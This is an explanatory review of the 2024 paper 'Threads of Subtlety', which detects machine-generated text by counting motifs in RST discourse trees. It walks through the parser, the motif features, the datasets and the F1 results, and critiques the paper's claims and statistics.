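# "Threads of Subtlety": detecting machine-generated text through discourse structure

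## The question the paper asks, and how a text can be described as a tree

Machine-generated text detection is the task of judging, from a text alone, whether a person or a language model wrote it. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and it writes by predicting one token after another. Most detectors analyze word choice. In *Threads of Subtlety*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) instead studied discourse structure, which is how the clauses, sentences and paragraphs of a text relate to one another. For example, one sentence may give the cause of another or contrast with it. They claim that people vary the structure of their texts more than language models do, and that a detector given information about structure gets better at telling human and machine text apart, even when the text has been reworded or is of a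 kind absent from the detector's training.

"Threads of Subtlety" appeared as a long paper at the August 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Bangkok. The first author, Zae Myung Kim, and the last, Dongyeop Kang, were both at the University of Minnesota, as was Preston Zhu. Kwang Hee Lee was at Kumoh National Institute of Technology in South Korea, and Vipul Raheja was at Grammarly. A research gift from Grammarly paid for most of the work, and the company has a stake in the subject because it sells a writing assistant. According to the acknowledgements, the authors used Grammarly and ChatGPT 3.5 to correct less fluent sentences, though not to generate new content, so the labels "human" and "machine" do not quite fit the paper itself.

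### Detection by word choice

The simplest detectors count features such as how often short word sequences or parts of speech occur. Others use a language model to measure how probable each word is given the words before it. If the actual words usually rank near the top of the model's predictions, a machine probably wrote the text, because generators favour probable words. A related method makes many slightly reworded versions of the passage and checks whether the original is more probable than they are, as machine text tends to be. Researchers also train classifiers by taking a pretrained language model and training it further on thousands of texts labelled "human" or "machine". Watermarking needs the cooperation of whoever runs the generator, who makes it favour a secret set of tokens. Someone who knows the set can then test a text for an excess of them.

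Kim and colleagues start from two weaknesses in existing detection methods. The first is that classifiers learn features specific to particular models and subject areas, so their accuracy drops sharply on out-of-distribution text, which comes from models or subjects missing from the training data. The second is that paraphrasing programs can change the wording of machine text while keeping its meaning. A detector that relies on wording then loses its evidence, even for models and subjects it has covered. Paraphrasing also weakens watermarks, because it removes the favoured tokens. Both problems remain. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) still tests on unfamiliar models, unfamiliar domains and paraphrased text, and adds that even a fully machine-written text may contain stretches that are hard to tell from human prose.

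Structure looks like a promising feature to examine next. Suppose a restaurant review complains about the price, gives a reason and then concedes that the soup was good. A program that rewords each sentence will leave the complaint, the reason and the concession in the same order. It may split or merge a few sentences, which can change the structure at the smallest scale, but the larger arrangement should survive. In 2001, Simon Corston-Oliver and two co-authors applied a similar idea when they used the branching of grammatical parse trees to recognise the output of machine translation systems. Each of those trees covered only one sentence, and Kim and colleagues wanted trees that cover the whole document.

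In its review of detection methods, *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas, 2026) cites the theoretical result that the best possible detector approaches chance as the generating model gets strong enough. The paper turns to structure as a deeper and possibly more robust signal, which it may well be in practice. But the theoretical limit applies to structure too. A program computes the tree from the text, so if human and machine texts followed exactly the same distribution, their trees would as well. Structure can help only while models imitate human wording better than they imitate human organisation.

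### Seven units and six relations

The structural description comes from Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which the linguists William Mann and Sandra Thompson set out in the 1980s. An analyst or a parsing program first divides the text into elementary discourse units (EDUs), which are roughly clauses. Neighbouring units are then combined, usually in pairs, and each combination gets a label that names the relation between its parts, such as Cause, Contrast, Condition or Elaboration. Each combined unit can then be joined to its neighbours in the same way, until one relation spans the whole text. The result is a tree with the EDUs as its leaves and the whole document as its root.

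In most RST relations, one part, the nucleus, carries the main point, and the other, the satellite, supports it. As a rough test, deleting the satellite removes some support or detail, while deleting the nucleus usually leaves the satellite with nothing to support. Some relations, such as Joint, have only nuclei because their parts are equally important.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the theory with a short passage by Steve Jobs, which divides into seven EDUs. In the first three, paraphrased here, Jobs says that (1) work will take up a large part of life, (2) the only route to satisfaction is to do work you believe is great, and (3) the only route to great work is to love it. Units 4 to 6 read "If you haven't found it yet, / keep looking. / Don't settle." In unit 7, he adds that, as in matters of the heart, people know the right thing when they find it. Six relations connect the seven units.

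| Parts that combine | Relation | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Joint | both |
| 1–2 and 3 | Joint | both |
| 4 and 5 | Condition | 5 |
| 4–5 and 6 | Joint | both |
| 4–6 and 7 | Elaboration | 4–6 |
| 1–3 and 4–7 | Joint | both |

The rows for units 4 to 7 show how one relation becomes part of another. "Keep looking" is advice, and the if-clause before it states when the advice applies, so units 4 and 5 form a Condition. "Don't settle", unit 6, is a second piece of advice with the same standing as the first. Because the if-clause is already attached to "Keep looking", unit 6 pairs with the whole Condition to form a Joint. Unit 7 elaborates on everything from 4 to 6, which places that Joint inside an Elaboration. The last row combines the Elaboration with the opening three units in another Joint. Because relations nest in this way, Kim and colleagues convert each tree into a graph whose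 edges can contain other edges.

The tree also leaves out a good deal. Units 1 to 3 form a chain of argument, from a life full of work to the need for great work to the need to love it. Each step depends on the one before, but the tree records only two Joints, which show that the parts stand next to each other. Another analyst might well have chosen stronger labels. Some of the real examples that Kim and colleagues print from their datasets are open to the same doubt. In a news report on a motor race, a clause that begins with "after he returned ahead" is labelled Background, where Temporal would seem just as natural. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that discourse relations are ambiguous and hard to parse automatically. This matters less for detection than it would for literary criticism, because consistent but coarse labelling can still reveal a difference between two groups of texts, provided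 that the errors do not depend on who wrote the text.

### Do people plan while machines improvise?

Kim and colleagues expect the trees to differ because human writers, they argue, use structure strategically to make a text clear and persuasive, and so often build it hierarchically. A language model generates each token from the tokens before it, and no step of that procedure explicitly represents a hierarchy. Their opening figure represents human writing with the tree of the Jobs passage, and machine writing with a motivational quote on the same theme, split into a row of tokens.

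The figure compares unlike things. The tree describes a finished text and the row of tokens describes a process of production. Jobs's words also came out one after another, and the machine's quote has an RST tree as well (the whole method depends on this). Nor does writing in sequence restrict what structures can come out. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over texts breaks down into next-token steps:

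$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the length of the text. "Any distribution" includes the distribution of human texts, so a model whose next-token predictions matched human writing perfectly would produce human trees in human proportions, however it worked internally. If the trees of real models differ from those of people, token-by-token output is therefore not enough to explain the difference, which must come from what the models learned, how developers tuned them afterwards, or how users prompt and sample from them.

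The premise that models do not look ahead internally is also shaky. Kim and colleagues concede that models may capture hierarchical structure to some degree as a by-product, especially in their self-attention matrices, the tables of numbers that govern how much each token draws on the others. More direct evidence of look-ahead came seven months after the conference, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Its researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". They found a representation of "rabbit" active before the second line began, although they had set out to show that the model did not plan and had expected it to settle the rhyme only at the end of that line. The model ended the line with "habit" when they suppressed this representation, and with "green", which did not rhyme,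 when they injected the concept "green".

Those interventions matter because information can be present inside a network without influencing anything. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses this distinction to define planning. A model improvises if it selects the rhyme word only on reaching the final position. It plans if a representation of that word is active at an earlier position and causally influences the tokens that lead up to it.

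How common such planning appears depends a lot on the test. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found much less evidence in three families of open models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a simple linear classifier could recover information about the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced that state with one from a run with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme at any substantial rate, at best in 63% of samples. The other models kept taking their rhyme from the last word of the first line. The two papers may not contradict each other, since a model could hold the rhyme at that last word and use it from there without moving it to the line break.

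These experiments all concern the end of a line of verse, which is about eight tokens away on average in Ma and Rui's data. The upper relations in an essay's tree span paragraphs, and none of the experiments tested for a plan on that scale. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's classifiers predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess from word frequencies. This is weak evidence against larger plans, because an intention to raise an objection in the next paragraph would not correspond to any particular token eight places ahead. Anthropic also cautions that its own method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts.

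The part of the premise about human writers is also weakly supported. People do plan their words ahead, but the datasets in *Threads of Subtlety* contain only finished texts, with no record of how anyone wrote them. Kim and colleagues themselves describe a casual Reddit reply as spontaneous and less structured than academic prose.

The empirical question still stands because it concerns texts, and because planning and variety are different properties. A model could plan every essay carefully and still arrive at much the same plan each time, which would make its trees fairly easy to tell from those of a thousand people with different habits. Sadallah and colleagues come close to testing this. They had four recent models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, write new introductions to 76 published linguistics articles. The models then wrote them again with definitions of the three standard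 moves of an introduction (establish a territory, find a niche in it, occupy the niche) and an instruction to plan the sequence of moves before writing. Human authors used 2.67 of the three moves on average, since some leave one out. The models averaged between 2.93 and 2.97 without the guidance and between 2.99 and 3.00 with it, so the instruction to plan went with less variety. This is not a clean test of planning, because the same prompt supplied the definitions, and listing three moves clearly encourages a model to use all three. The moves also belong to a different scheme from RST. Still, these results make it hard to think that planning alone would make machine texts as varied as human ones.

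The Minnesota group had seen signs of the same uniformity before *Threads of Subtlety*. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, January 2024) broadly surveyed how machine-made data differs from human data. For one part of the survey, the group parsed human and machine texts into RST trees, turned the trees into graphs and counted discourse motifs, which are small patterns of linked nodes and relation labels that recur across many documents. In Yelp reviews, people used more Temporal and Evaluation relations, while the models supplied more Background about the place. The mix of motifs changed considerably across reviews, arguments and news summaries in the human texts but stayed fairly stable in the machine texts.

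Das and colleagues offered this as a preliminary observation and trained no detector on the motifs. They also recommended structural measures for making generated text more humanlike, for example by ranking several candidate texts and keeping the best. This could make detection harder, because developers can try to remove the differences that researchers measure. Das and colleagues did not establish whether differences in averages over whole collections are strong enough to help classify a single document. Kim and colleagues set out to test this.

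## How a document becomes a set of motif counts

To test whether structure helps classify a single document, Kim and colleagues have to turn each document into a list of numbers whose entries mean the same thing for every text. A parser produces the RST tree, a conversion step turns the tree into a graph, and a program counts how often each motif in a fixed set occurs in the graph. The Steve Jobs passage, with seven units and six relations, is small enough that a reader can work through most of these steps by hand.

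### From text to tree

The parser comes from *DMRST* (2021) by Liu, Shi and Chen. It uses a pretrained language model to convert each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context, and uses these vectors to mark where each EDU begins and ends. It then builds the tree from the top down. It cuts the text in two, labels the relation between the two parts and which of them is a nucleus, and repeats this on each part until only single units remain. To produce the tree of the Jobs passage, it would first cut after unit 3 and label that cut Joint, then cut units 1 to 3 after unit 2, and so on.

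The parser uses 18 relation labels. Every cut produces exactly two parts, so a text with $n$ units always has $n-1$ relations. A list of five equal points therefore becomes four Joints, some nested inside others, which means that part of the depth in these trees comes from the two-part rule rather than from the writer.

### From tree to graph

Because RST relations nest, Kim and colleagues treat each one as a hyperedge, an edge that can contain other edges. A graph with edges of this kind is a recursive hypergraph, and standard network software cannot process it directly. Kim and colleagues therefore unfold it into an ordinary graph by giving every relation a node of its own. If $V$ is the set of units and $E$ the set of relations, the new graph has nodes $V'$ and edges $E'$:

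$$V'=V\cup E,\qquad E'=\{(u,w) : (u,w)\in E \ \text{ or } \ u\in w\}$$

Two nodes share an edge if a relation joins them, or if one node represents a relation and the other is part of it. For example, the Condition relation between units 4 and 5 becomes a node named "4–5". An edge labelled Condition joins units 4 and 5, and two edges with the neutral label "hyp." (for hyperedge) connect those units to node 4–5, forming a triangle.

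The same happens at every relation, so the graph of any RST tree is a union of triangles. The paper proves this theorem by induction on the number of units. A tree with two units has one relation and gives one triangle. Now suppose the claim holds for every tree with fewer than $n$ units, and take a tree with $n$ units. Its top relation joins a part $x$ with $n-k$ units to a part $y$ with $k$ units. Each part is either a single unit, which is a node, or a smaller tree, which is a union of triangles by assumption. The top relation adds a node connected to both $x$ and $y$, and an edge between $x$ and $y$. This forms one more triangle, so the whole graph is a union of triangles.

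Each relation adds one triangle to the graph, and no two triangles share an edge, because every node except the root is a part of exactly one relation. The graph of a text with $n$ units therefore has $2n-1$ nodes, $n-1$ triangles and $3(n-1)$ edges. For the Jobs passage, that is 13 nodes (seven units and six relations), 6 triangles and 18 edges, if we count the two-way edge of a relation with only nuclei, such as Joint, as one edge.

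### What the motifs can distinguish

Kim and colleagues use the theorem to justify building their motifs from triads. They found 69 different triads, and their drawings of all 69 show what the method can and cannot capture. The drawings fall into three groups, one for each way that three nodes of such a graph can be connected. The last column below counts each kind in the Jobs graph, assuming that three nodes match a motif only if the edges among them are exactly those of the motif.

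| Three connected nodes | Triads of this kind among the 69 | Occurrences in the Jobs graph |
|---|---|---|
| A relation and its two parts (a closed triangle) | 27 | 6 |
| Two parts of a relation, and a piece of one of them | 41 | 10 |
| A piece, the part that contains it, and the relation above that part | 1 | 10 |

Of the 27 closed triangles, 15 have a one-way relation edge and 12 have a two-way edge. Nine relations, including Contrast, Temporal and Cause, appear in both forms because the parser can label them with one nucleus or two. Each combination of label and form has only one closed triangle, so "If you haven't found it yet, keep looking" and "Keep looking if you haven't found it yet" produce the same triangle. The triangle is also the same whether a part is a single clause or half the document.

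The open triads show that a part has pieces of its own, but their total number does not reflect the shape of the tree. Any binary tree with $n$ units has $n-1$ occurrences of the first kind and $2(n-2)$ each of the second and third, so an evenly branching tree and a long chain with the same number of units have the same totals. The distribution of labels over these patterns does vary from text to text. Since each triad has at most one relation label, it cannot show that a Condition is inside a Joint.

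Larger motifs can show how relations nest. Kim and colleagues join pairs of triads at their nodes to make "double-triads", then join double-triads to single triads to make "triple-triads". In the Jobs graph, the triangle for the Condition (units 4 and 5) and the triangle for the Joint above it share node 4–5, so together they form a double-triad with five nodes. Adding the triangle for the Elaboration above the Joint gives a triple-triad with seven nodes, which shows that a Condition lies within a Joint within an Elaboration.

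This procedure yielded 592 double-triads and 2,394 triple-triads, which together with the 69 single triads make 3,055 motifs. Kim and colleagues describe joining triads "at all possible nodes" and discarding duplicates, but that rule alone would produce more than 592 double-triads. The 15 one-way triangles alone form 105 pairs, and each pair can be joined at nine combinations of nodes, which gives 945 different double-triads. Presumably the list contains only combinations that occur in their parsed texts.

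### Frequency, depth and rarity

In each document graph $g$, the program counts the occurrences of a motif $m$, written $c(m,g)$ here, and divides them by $T(g)$, the number of occurrences of all motifs together. The result is the motif frequency $f(m,g)$ of that document. For a collection of $N$ graphs, $g_1$ to $g_N$, the motif frequency $F(m)$ is the average:

$$f(m,g)=\frac{c(m,g)}{T(g)},\qquad F(m)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(m,g_i)$$

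To capture where in the tree a motif occurs, Kim and colleagues measure the distance $d(v,v_{\text{root}})$ of each of its nodes from the root. With $S(m,g)$ as the set of occurrences of $m$ in $g$, and $V_{g'}$ as the nodes of one occurrence $g'$, the mean depth is

$$\bar d(m,g)=\frac{1}{|S(m,g)|}\sum_{g'\in S(m,g)}\frac{1}{|V_{g'}|}\sum_{v\in V_{g'}}d(v,v_{\text{root}})$$

The feature that they actually use is the weighted average depth, which multiplies this mean by the motif's frequency in the document:

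$$D(m)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(m,g_i)\,\bar d(m,g_i)$$

Their third measure, MF-IDF, adapts a score that search engines use to find the words most characteristic of a page. It multiplies a motif's frequency in one graph by a factor that grows as $N_m$, the number of graphs in the collection that contain the motif, gets smaller:

$$\text{MF-IDF}(m,g)=f(m,g)\cdot\log\frac{1+N}{1+N_m}$$

Suppose a graph contains 20 motif occurrences, two of which are of a particular triangle. The nodes of one occurrence lie at depths 1, 2 and 2, and those of the other at depths 3, 4 and 4. The triangle appears in 99 of the collection's 999 graphs.

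- Motif frequency is $2/20=0.10$.
- Mean depth is $(1+2+2+3+4+4)/6\approx 2.67$, so weighted average depth is $0.10\times 2.67\approx 0.27$.
- MF-IDF is $0.10\times\ln(1000/100)\approx 0.23$, with the natural logarithm.

Weighted average depth depends on a motif's frequency as well as its position. A triangle half as frequent and twice as deep would also score 0.27, and a motif that becomes more common at the same position gets a higher score. A classifier that also has the frequency could in principle divide the weighted depth by it to recover the position. But anyone who compares only the weighted depths of human and machine texts may mistake a difference in frequency for a difference in position.

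MF-IDF also gives a score of zero to any motif that occurs in every graph, because the logarithm of 1 is zero, even if machine texts contain that motif three times as often as human ones. The triad made up only of "hyp." edges comes close to this case, because it occurs in every text with at least three units. Common relations such as Elaboration also lose most of their weight in a collection of longer texts.

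Kim and colleagues keep only the motifs with MF-IDF scores above a threshold of one standard deviation, though they do not explain how they combine a motif's scores from many documents into one. This leaves 31 single, 96 double and 80 triple triads, 207 of the original 3,055. The formula does not use the labels "human" and "machine"; it favours motifs that are prominent in some documents and absent from many others. Leaving out the labels reduces the risk of picking motifs that separate the two classes by chance, but some of the 207 may be useless for detection and some useful motifs may have been discarded.

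### What each classifier receives

The motif features for each document are the frequency and weighted average depth of each of the 207 selected motifs, 414 numbers in total. Kim and colleagues gave these numbers to three kinds of classifier, which differ in their other inputs.

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts documents by a series of thresholds. It received only the motif features, not the words, so its accuracy measures how well discourse structure alone can identify machine-generated text.

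A graph attention network works on the document graph. It starts with a vector for each node, which encodes a short description of the node, including whether it is a nucleus or a satellite and, for an EDU, the text of the unit. The edges carry vectors for the names of the relations. The network repeatedly updates each node's vector with a weighted mixture of the neighbouring nodes' vectors, using weights that it learns in training. It then averages all the node vectors, and in one version Kim and colleagues append the motif features to this average. These features only summarise the graph, which the network already receives in full along with the text.

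Longformer, a pretrained language model for long inputs, receives the full text as a sequence of tokens. In the version with motifs, Kim and colleagues add the motif features to Longformer's summary vector for the text, just before the final decision. They modelled this classifier on an existing Longformer detector but trained a single one for all ten subject areas in the data, without tuning a separate decision threshold for each. This is the cleanest of the comparisons because plain Longformer gets no tree, so any gain from the motif features should come from information that Longformer had not extracted from the words.

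To check their choice of features, Kim and colleagues also compared the selected triads with the edges that most influenced the graph attention network's decisions. Across documents, the number of selected triads correlated with the number of influential edges at about 0.99. This is weak evidence for their choice, although they find it striking. A text with twice as many units has roughly twice as many triads and edges of every sort, so document length alone could produce a correlation that high.

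### How much do the parser's errors matter?

Every later step depends on the tree, and the parser often gets the tree wrong. Liu and colleagues tested DMRST on English news articles that linguists had parsed by hand. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of the parser's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it finds. Out of 100, DMRST scored 96.5 for the boundaries of units, 70.4 for grouping units into the right spans, and 50.1 for spans that also have the right nucleus and relation. This means that about half of the labelled relations match those of the human annotators.

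Parsers have improved only a little since then. *Bridging Discourse Treebanks with a Unified Rhetorical Structure Parser* (Chistova, 2025) reports 53.5 for the same full measure on the same news collection. Accuracy also falls on unfamiliar kinds of text. One of Chistova's parsers, trained on a mixed collection of English genres, scored 47.4 on new texts from that collection and 38.6 on a set that follows the same annotation rules but consists of other genres, such as poetry, legal documents and medical notes. DMRST's English training data came mainly from *Wall Street Journal* articles, and Liu and colleagues warn that a parser trained this way may do badly on scientific prose. Kim and colleagues applied DMRST to restaurant reviews, Reddit arguments, short stories and scientific descriptions, and did not measure its accuracy on any of them.

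These errors complicate the argument of *Threads of Subtlety* in two ways. Chistova notes that the hand-parsed collections are large enough to teach a parser unit boundaries and local relations but too small to teach it the global structure of documents. The upper levels of the tree, which Kim and colleagues expect to survive paraphrasing, are therefore probably the least reliable part. The parser also relies on wording, so if a paraphrase drops a "because", it may switch from Cause to Elaboration even though the reasoning has not changed. The motif counts are therefore less independent of wording than the term "structure" suggests.

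Some of the errors may also depend on whether a person or a model wrote the text. The parser was trained on human writing and may, for instance, label smooth, standard prose more consistently than a careless review. A detector could use such a difference, but it would partly reflect the parser's behaviour rather than how people and models organise their texts.

In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) built a detector called RACE that also starts from RST trees, and ran it with two parsers while leaving the rest unchanged. They measured the detection rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of a class that the detector catches when its threshold lets 1% of other texts be wrongly assigned to that class. Averaged over RACE's four classes, the rate was 82.93% with DMRST and 83.06% with a parser called IsaNLP. The gap of 0.13 points is well below the standard deviation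 between training runs, which was 0.57 with IsaNLP, so RACE evidently does not rely on the quirks of one parser.

This is only partly reassuring, because the two parsers are closely related. IsaNLP comes from Chistova's *Bilingual Rhetorical Structure Parsing with Large Parallel Annotations* (2024), which built on the DMRST design, according to Chistova's 2025 paper. Li and colleagues used a version trained on the same *Wall Street Journal* collection. The two parsers may well make many of the same mistakes, including any that depend on whether a human or a machine wrote the text. RACE also uses the wording of every unit. When Li and colleagues removed the relation labels altogether, its average detection rate fell only to 78.98%, so even badly assigned labels might have lowered the rate by just a few points. Motif counts depend on the labels much more directly, and Li and colleagues did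 not repeat the parser swap with Longformer with motifs. A stronger test would use a parser with a different design and different training texts, or have linguists parse a sample of human and machine documents by hand.

The parser also limits how long a document can be. Kim and colleagues generated stories of up to 8,000 tokens, about ten pages, because existing datasets consist mostly of texts of 200 to 500 tokens, too short to show much large-scale organisation. But the stories that GPT-4 continued freely from a human opening paragraph were too long for DMRST, so they left those stories out of the experiments. They suggest parsing long documents in pieces and merging the graphs, which would still require a way to find the relations between the pieces.

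Counting is also slow. To count a motif, the program must find every matching group of nodes in every graph, and the number of candidate groups rises steeply with the size of the motif. Kim and colleagues sped this up by giving matching patterns a common code and spreading the documents over many processors. Parsing and counting still took about 9.5 hours for their whole dataset on a 32-core workstation, though each text needs this only once. Li and colleagues, who recomputed the motifs for 16,000 texts, report that extraction alone took more than three hours. Kim and colleagues considered motifs larger than triple-triads infeasible with their approach. The seven nodes of a triple-triad cover about half of the Jobs graph, but an essay with 50 units has a graph of 99 nodes, where even the largest motifs describe only small neighbourhoods. The features reflect the overall plan of such an essay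 only indirectly, through the depths at which those neighbourhoods lie.

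## What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues tested their detectors on two public datasets and one of their own. Most of the machine text came from models from 2022 and 2023, the newest of which was GPT-4, so the scores apply to that generation of models.

### The texts

The first dataset, HC3, comes from *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It pairs human answers with the answers ChatGPT gave to the same questions soon after its release. The English part has 24,322 questions, 58,546 human answers and 26,903 ChatGPT answers. Nearly nine in ten of the human answers come from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and the rest concern medicine, finance, computing and general knowledge. ChatGPT's answers averaged 198 words and the human answers 143. Volunteers noticed that ChatGPT tended to define the main concept, explain the details step by step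 and finish with a summary, while people strayed from the question and used slang. A detector can therefore use many clues in HC3 besides discourse structure.

DeepfakeTextDetect is a larger and harder dataset. Yafu Li, Qintong Li and colleagues introduced it in *MAGE* (2023). It contains about 448,000 texts from ten sources, including Yelp reviews, Reddit arguments, news, short stories and scientific abstracts. The machine texts come from 27 models, ranging from a 125-million-parameter version of OPT to GPT-3.5. Usually the model had to continue the first 30 words of a human text. Researchers now call the dataset MAGE, and *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) still uses it as a hard benchmark, although the models that generated its texts are old.

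"Threads of Subtlety" also includes two extra test sets. The first uses GPT-4 and four kinds of text that are absent from the training data: news from another source, everyday dialogues, biomedical answers and film reviews, with 200 examples of each. For the second, GPT-3.5 paraphrased these texts one sentence at a time. These appear to be the sets that Kim and colleagues call out-of-distribution and paraphrased out-of-distribution.

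Kim and colleagues built the third dataset, TenPageStories, from 20 stories that Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, posted in early November 2023. GPT-4 replaced one, three or five paragraphs at a time. The prompt included the story so far, the human-written paragraph after the gap, and a target length. In a constrained version, it also included the first and last sentences of the missing passage. Despite the late posting date, the stories may have been in GPT-4's training data, because they are in the public domain and may have been available elsewhere for years.

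### Scores on the public datasets

The table gives the F1 scores. "Standard" is the ordinary test set of DeepfakeTextDetect, and the last two columns are the extra test sets.

| Detector | HC3 | Standard | Out-of-distribution | Paraphrased out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all 3,055 motifs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Random forest, 207 selected motifs | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
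| Graph attention network | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Graph attention network with motifs | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Longformer | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Longformer with motifs | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

Motifs alone are a weak signal. The random forest with the selected motifs scores between 0.49 and 0.61, while guessing would score about 0.5 if the classes are equal in size and the score is an average over both. (People do little better. Yafu Li and colleagues hired three linguistics students to judge a sample of the standard test, and the students correctly identified 54.5% of texts, averaged over the two classes.) The score of 0.55 on HC3 is surprising because the volunteers could describe in one sentence how ChatGPT organises its answers. But the pattern of definition, steps and summary spans a whole answer, and the motifs cover only small neighbourhoods of the tree.

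Cutting the list from 3,055 motifs to 207 does not lower the scores. Adding motif counts raises the graph attention network's score on HC3 by 0.06 even though the network already has the full graph, which suggests that it was not extracting these counts well by itself.

The gains for Longformer matter most, since it is by far the strongest detector. They are 0.01 on HC3, 0.03 on the standard test, 0.08 on out-of-distribution text and 0.02 after paraphrasing. Kim and colleagues describe the improvement on paraphrased text as significant, but they report no repeated training runs, error bars or significance tests. Yafu Li and colleagues trained a plain Longformer five times on the standard data, and its average recall (the share of each class it identified correctly, averaged over the two classes) had a standard deviation of 1.12 points. The difference between two single runs would then have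 a standard deviation of about 1.6 points from chance alone. Judged against that variation, the gain of three points on the standard test is probably real, while the gains on HC3 and paraphrased text could easily be due to chance.

The gain of 0.08 is too large to dismiss in this way, but it may not come from better recognition of structure. In *MAGE*, plain Longformer caught 99.1% of the GPT-4 texts but recognised only 52.5% of the human ones. With classes of equal size, that gives an F1 of 0.74 averaged over the two, the same score that Kim and colleagues report for plain Longformer. When Yafu Li and colleagues changed only the decision threshold, the detector recognised 88.8% of human texts and 84.1% of machine texts, which gives an F1 of 0.86. Changing the threshold can therefore raise the score more than the motifs did, without any new information about the text.

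Perhaps the motif features only made Longformer slower to call unfamiliar text machine-written. The paraphrased set fits this explanation fairly well, since the same change of threshold lowered average recall there from 66.9% to 62.9%, and the motifs brought almost no gain. A score that does not depend on the threshold would help test this explanation, such as the probability that the detector ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text, but Kim and colleagues report only F1. They chose not to tune thresholds for individual subject areas, which is a reasonable way to test a general detector. A better default threshold has practical value, but it would be much weaker support for the claim that structure separates human from machine writing.

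For the paraphrased set, Yafu Li and colleagues also paraphrased the human texts and labelled the results machine-generated. If paraphrasing leaves the larger organisation intact, as Kim and colleagues believe, those texts still have their human structure, and a detector that had learned human organisation would get many of them wrong. Yet the random forest scores 0.61 on this set, its best result on any set, compared with 0.49 on the unparaphrased set. Surviving structure cannot explain that increase. It might come from a different proportion of human and machine texts, or from some regular effect of GPT-3.5's rewording on the parser.

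### Gaps in long stories

On TenPageStories, Kim and colleagues used the Longformer detectors that they had already trained. The columns give the number of paragraphs in each gap.

| Detector | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1, constrained | 3, constrained | 5, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Longformer with motifs | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

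These are the largest gains in the paper, up to 0.26 for five-paragraph gaps. The low scores come mainly from human stories that the detectors called machine-written. The paper counts these as false negatives, which implies that "human" is its positive class; most work on detection would call them false positives. This error can lead to honest writers being accused of using a machine, and plain Longformer made the same error on unfamiliar text in *MAGE*. A shift in threshold could therefore explain much of the improvement here too.

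The sample is also small. All the versions derive from the same 20 stories, so the results in the six columns are not independent. If each original counts as one document, changing one verdict shifts the share of human stories recognised by five percentage points.

Kim and colleagues observe that detection improves as the gaps get longer, but this holds only for the unconstrained versions. On the constrained ones, the detector with motifs stays near 0.70 throughout. The likely reason is that the unconstrained "machine" stories still contain human writing, and less of it as the gaps lengthen. According to the paper's appendix, they keep one human paragraph after every gap, so about half the paragraphs are human with one-paragraph gaps and about a sixth with five-paragraph gaps. In the constrained versions, GPT-4 rewrites every paragraph. This would also explain why plain Longformer detects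 the constrained stories more accurately, although their prompts contain more of the original.

### Which relations differ

Kim and colleagues also compared how prominent each motif is in human and machine text. For five subject areas, the table lists the relations in the five single triads that lean most towards human text by MF-IDF, and in the five that lean most towards machine text. For TenPageStories, it lists the relations that the paper singles out by plain frequency.

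| Texts | More prominent in human text | More prominent in machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Temporal, Evaluation | Background, Textual Organization, Contrast |
| Stories from Reddit prompts | Temporal, Same-Unit, Evaluation | Background, Joint |
| Reddit arguments | Joint, Same-Unit, Condition, Attribution | Background, Cause, Contrast, Explanation |
| News | Joint, Same-Unit, Attribution | Background, Cause |
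| Scientific abstracts | Temporal, Manner-Means, Background | Explanation, Contrast, Same-Unit |
| TenPageStories | Joint | Elaboration, Temporal |

Some of this makes intuitive sense, since a customer reviewing a restaurant tells what happened and then judges it, while a model describes the restaurant. Das and colleagues had found the same contrast in Yelp reviews using the same parser.

No relation marks human or machine text in every dataset. Temporal relations are more common in human text in reviews and Reddit stories, but more common in machine text in TenPageStories, where their share grows with the length of the gap. Joint shows the opposite pattern in fiction, where it is more common in machine text in the Reddit stories and in human text in TenPageStories. The two fiction collections differ in their human writers (Reddit users in one, published authors in the other), models and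 task, so it is impossible to tell which of these differences caused the reversals. One passage in the appendix describes Joint as the leading marker of human text in the Reddit stories, but the paper's charts show it is more common in the machine text.

These reversals help explain why motifs alone do so poorly on the standard test, where one classifier must handle all ten subject areas. The same pattern suggests human writing in one area and machine writing in another, and the random forest is not told which area a text comes from. Yafu Li and colleagues similarly found that human and machine texts differed clearly in their parts of speech and named entities within one subject area, but hardly at all when the researchers pooled many areas and models.

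Parsers use Same-Unit to reconnect the parts of a clause that another clause interrupts, so it is not really a rhetorical relation. In the paper's example from a human story, "living with deer" interrupts a sentence about a man in the middle of nowhere. Same-Unit's prominence in three kinds of human text probably reflects how sentences are built, a more surface-level feature than the large-scale organisation that motivated the method.

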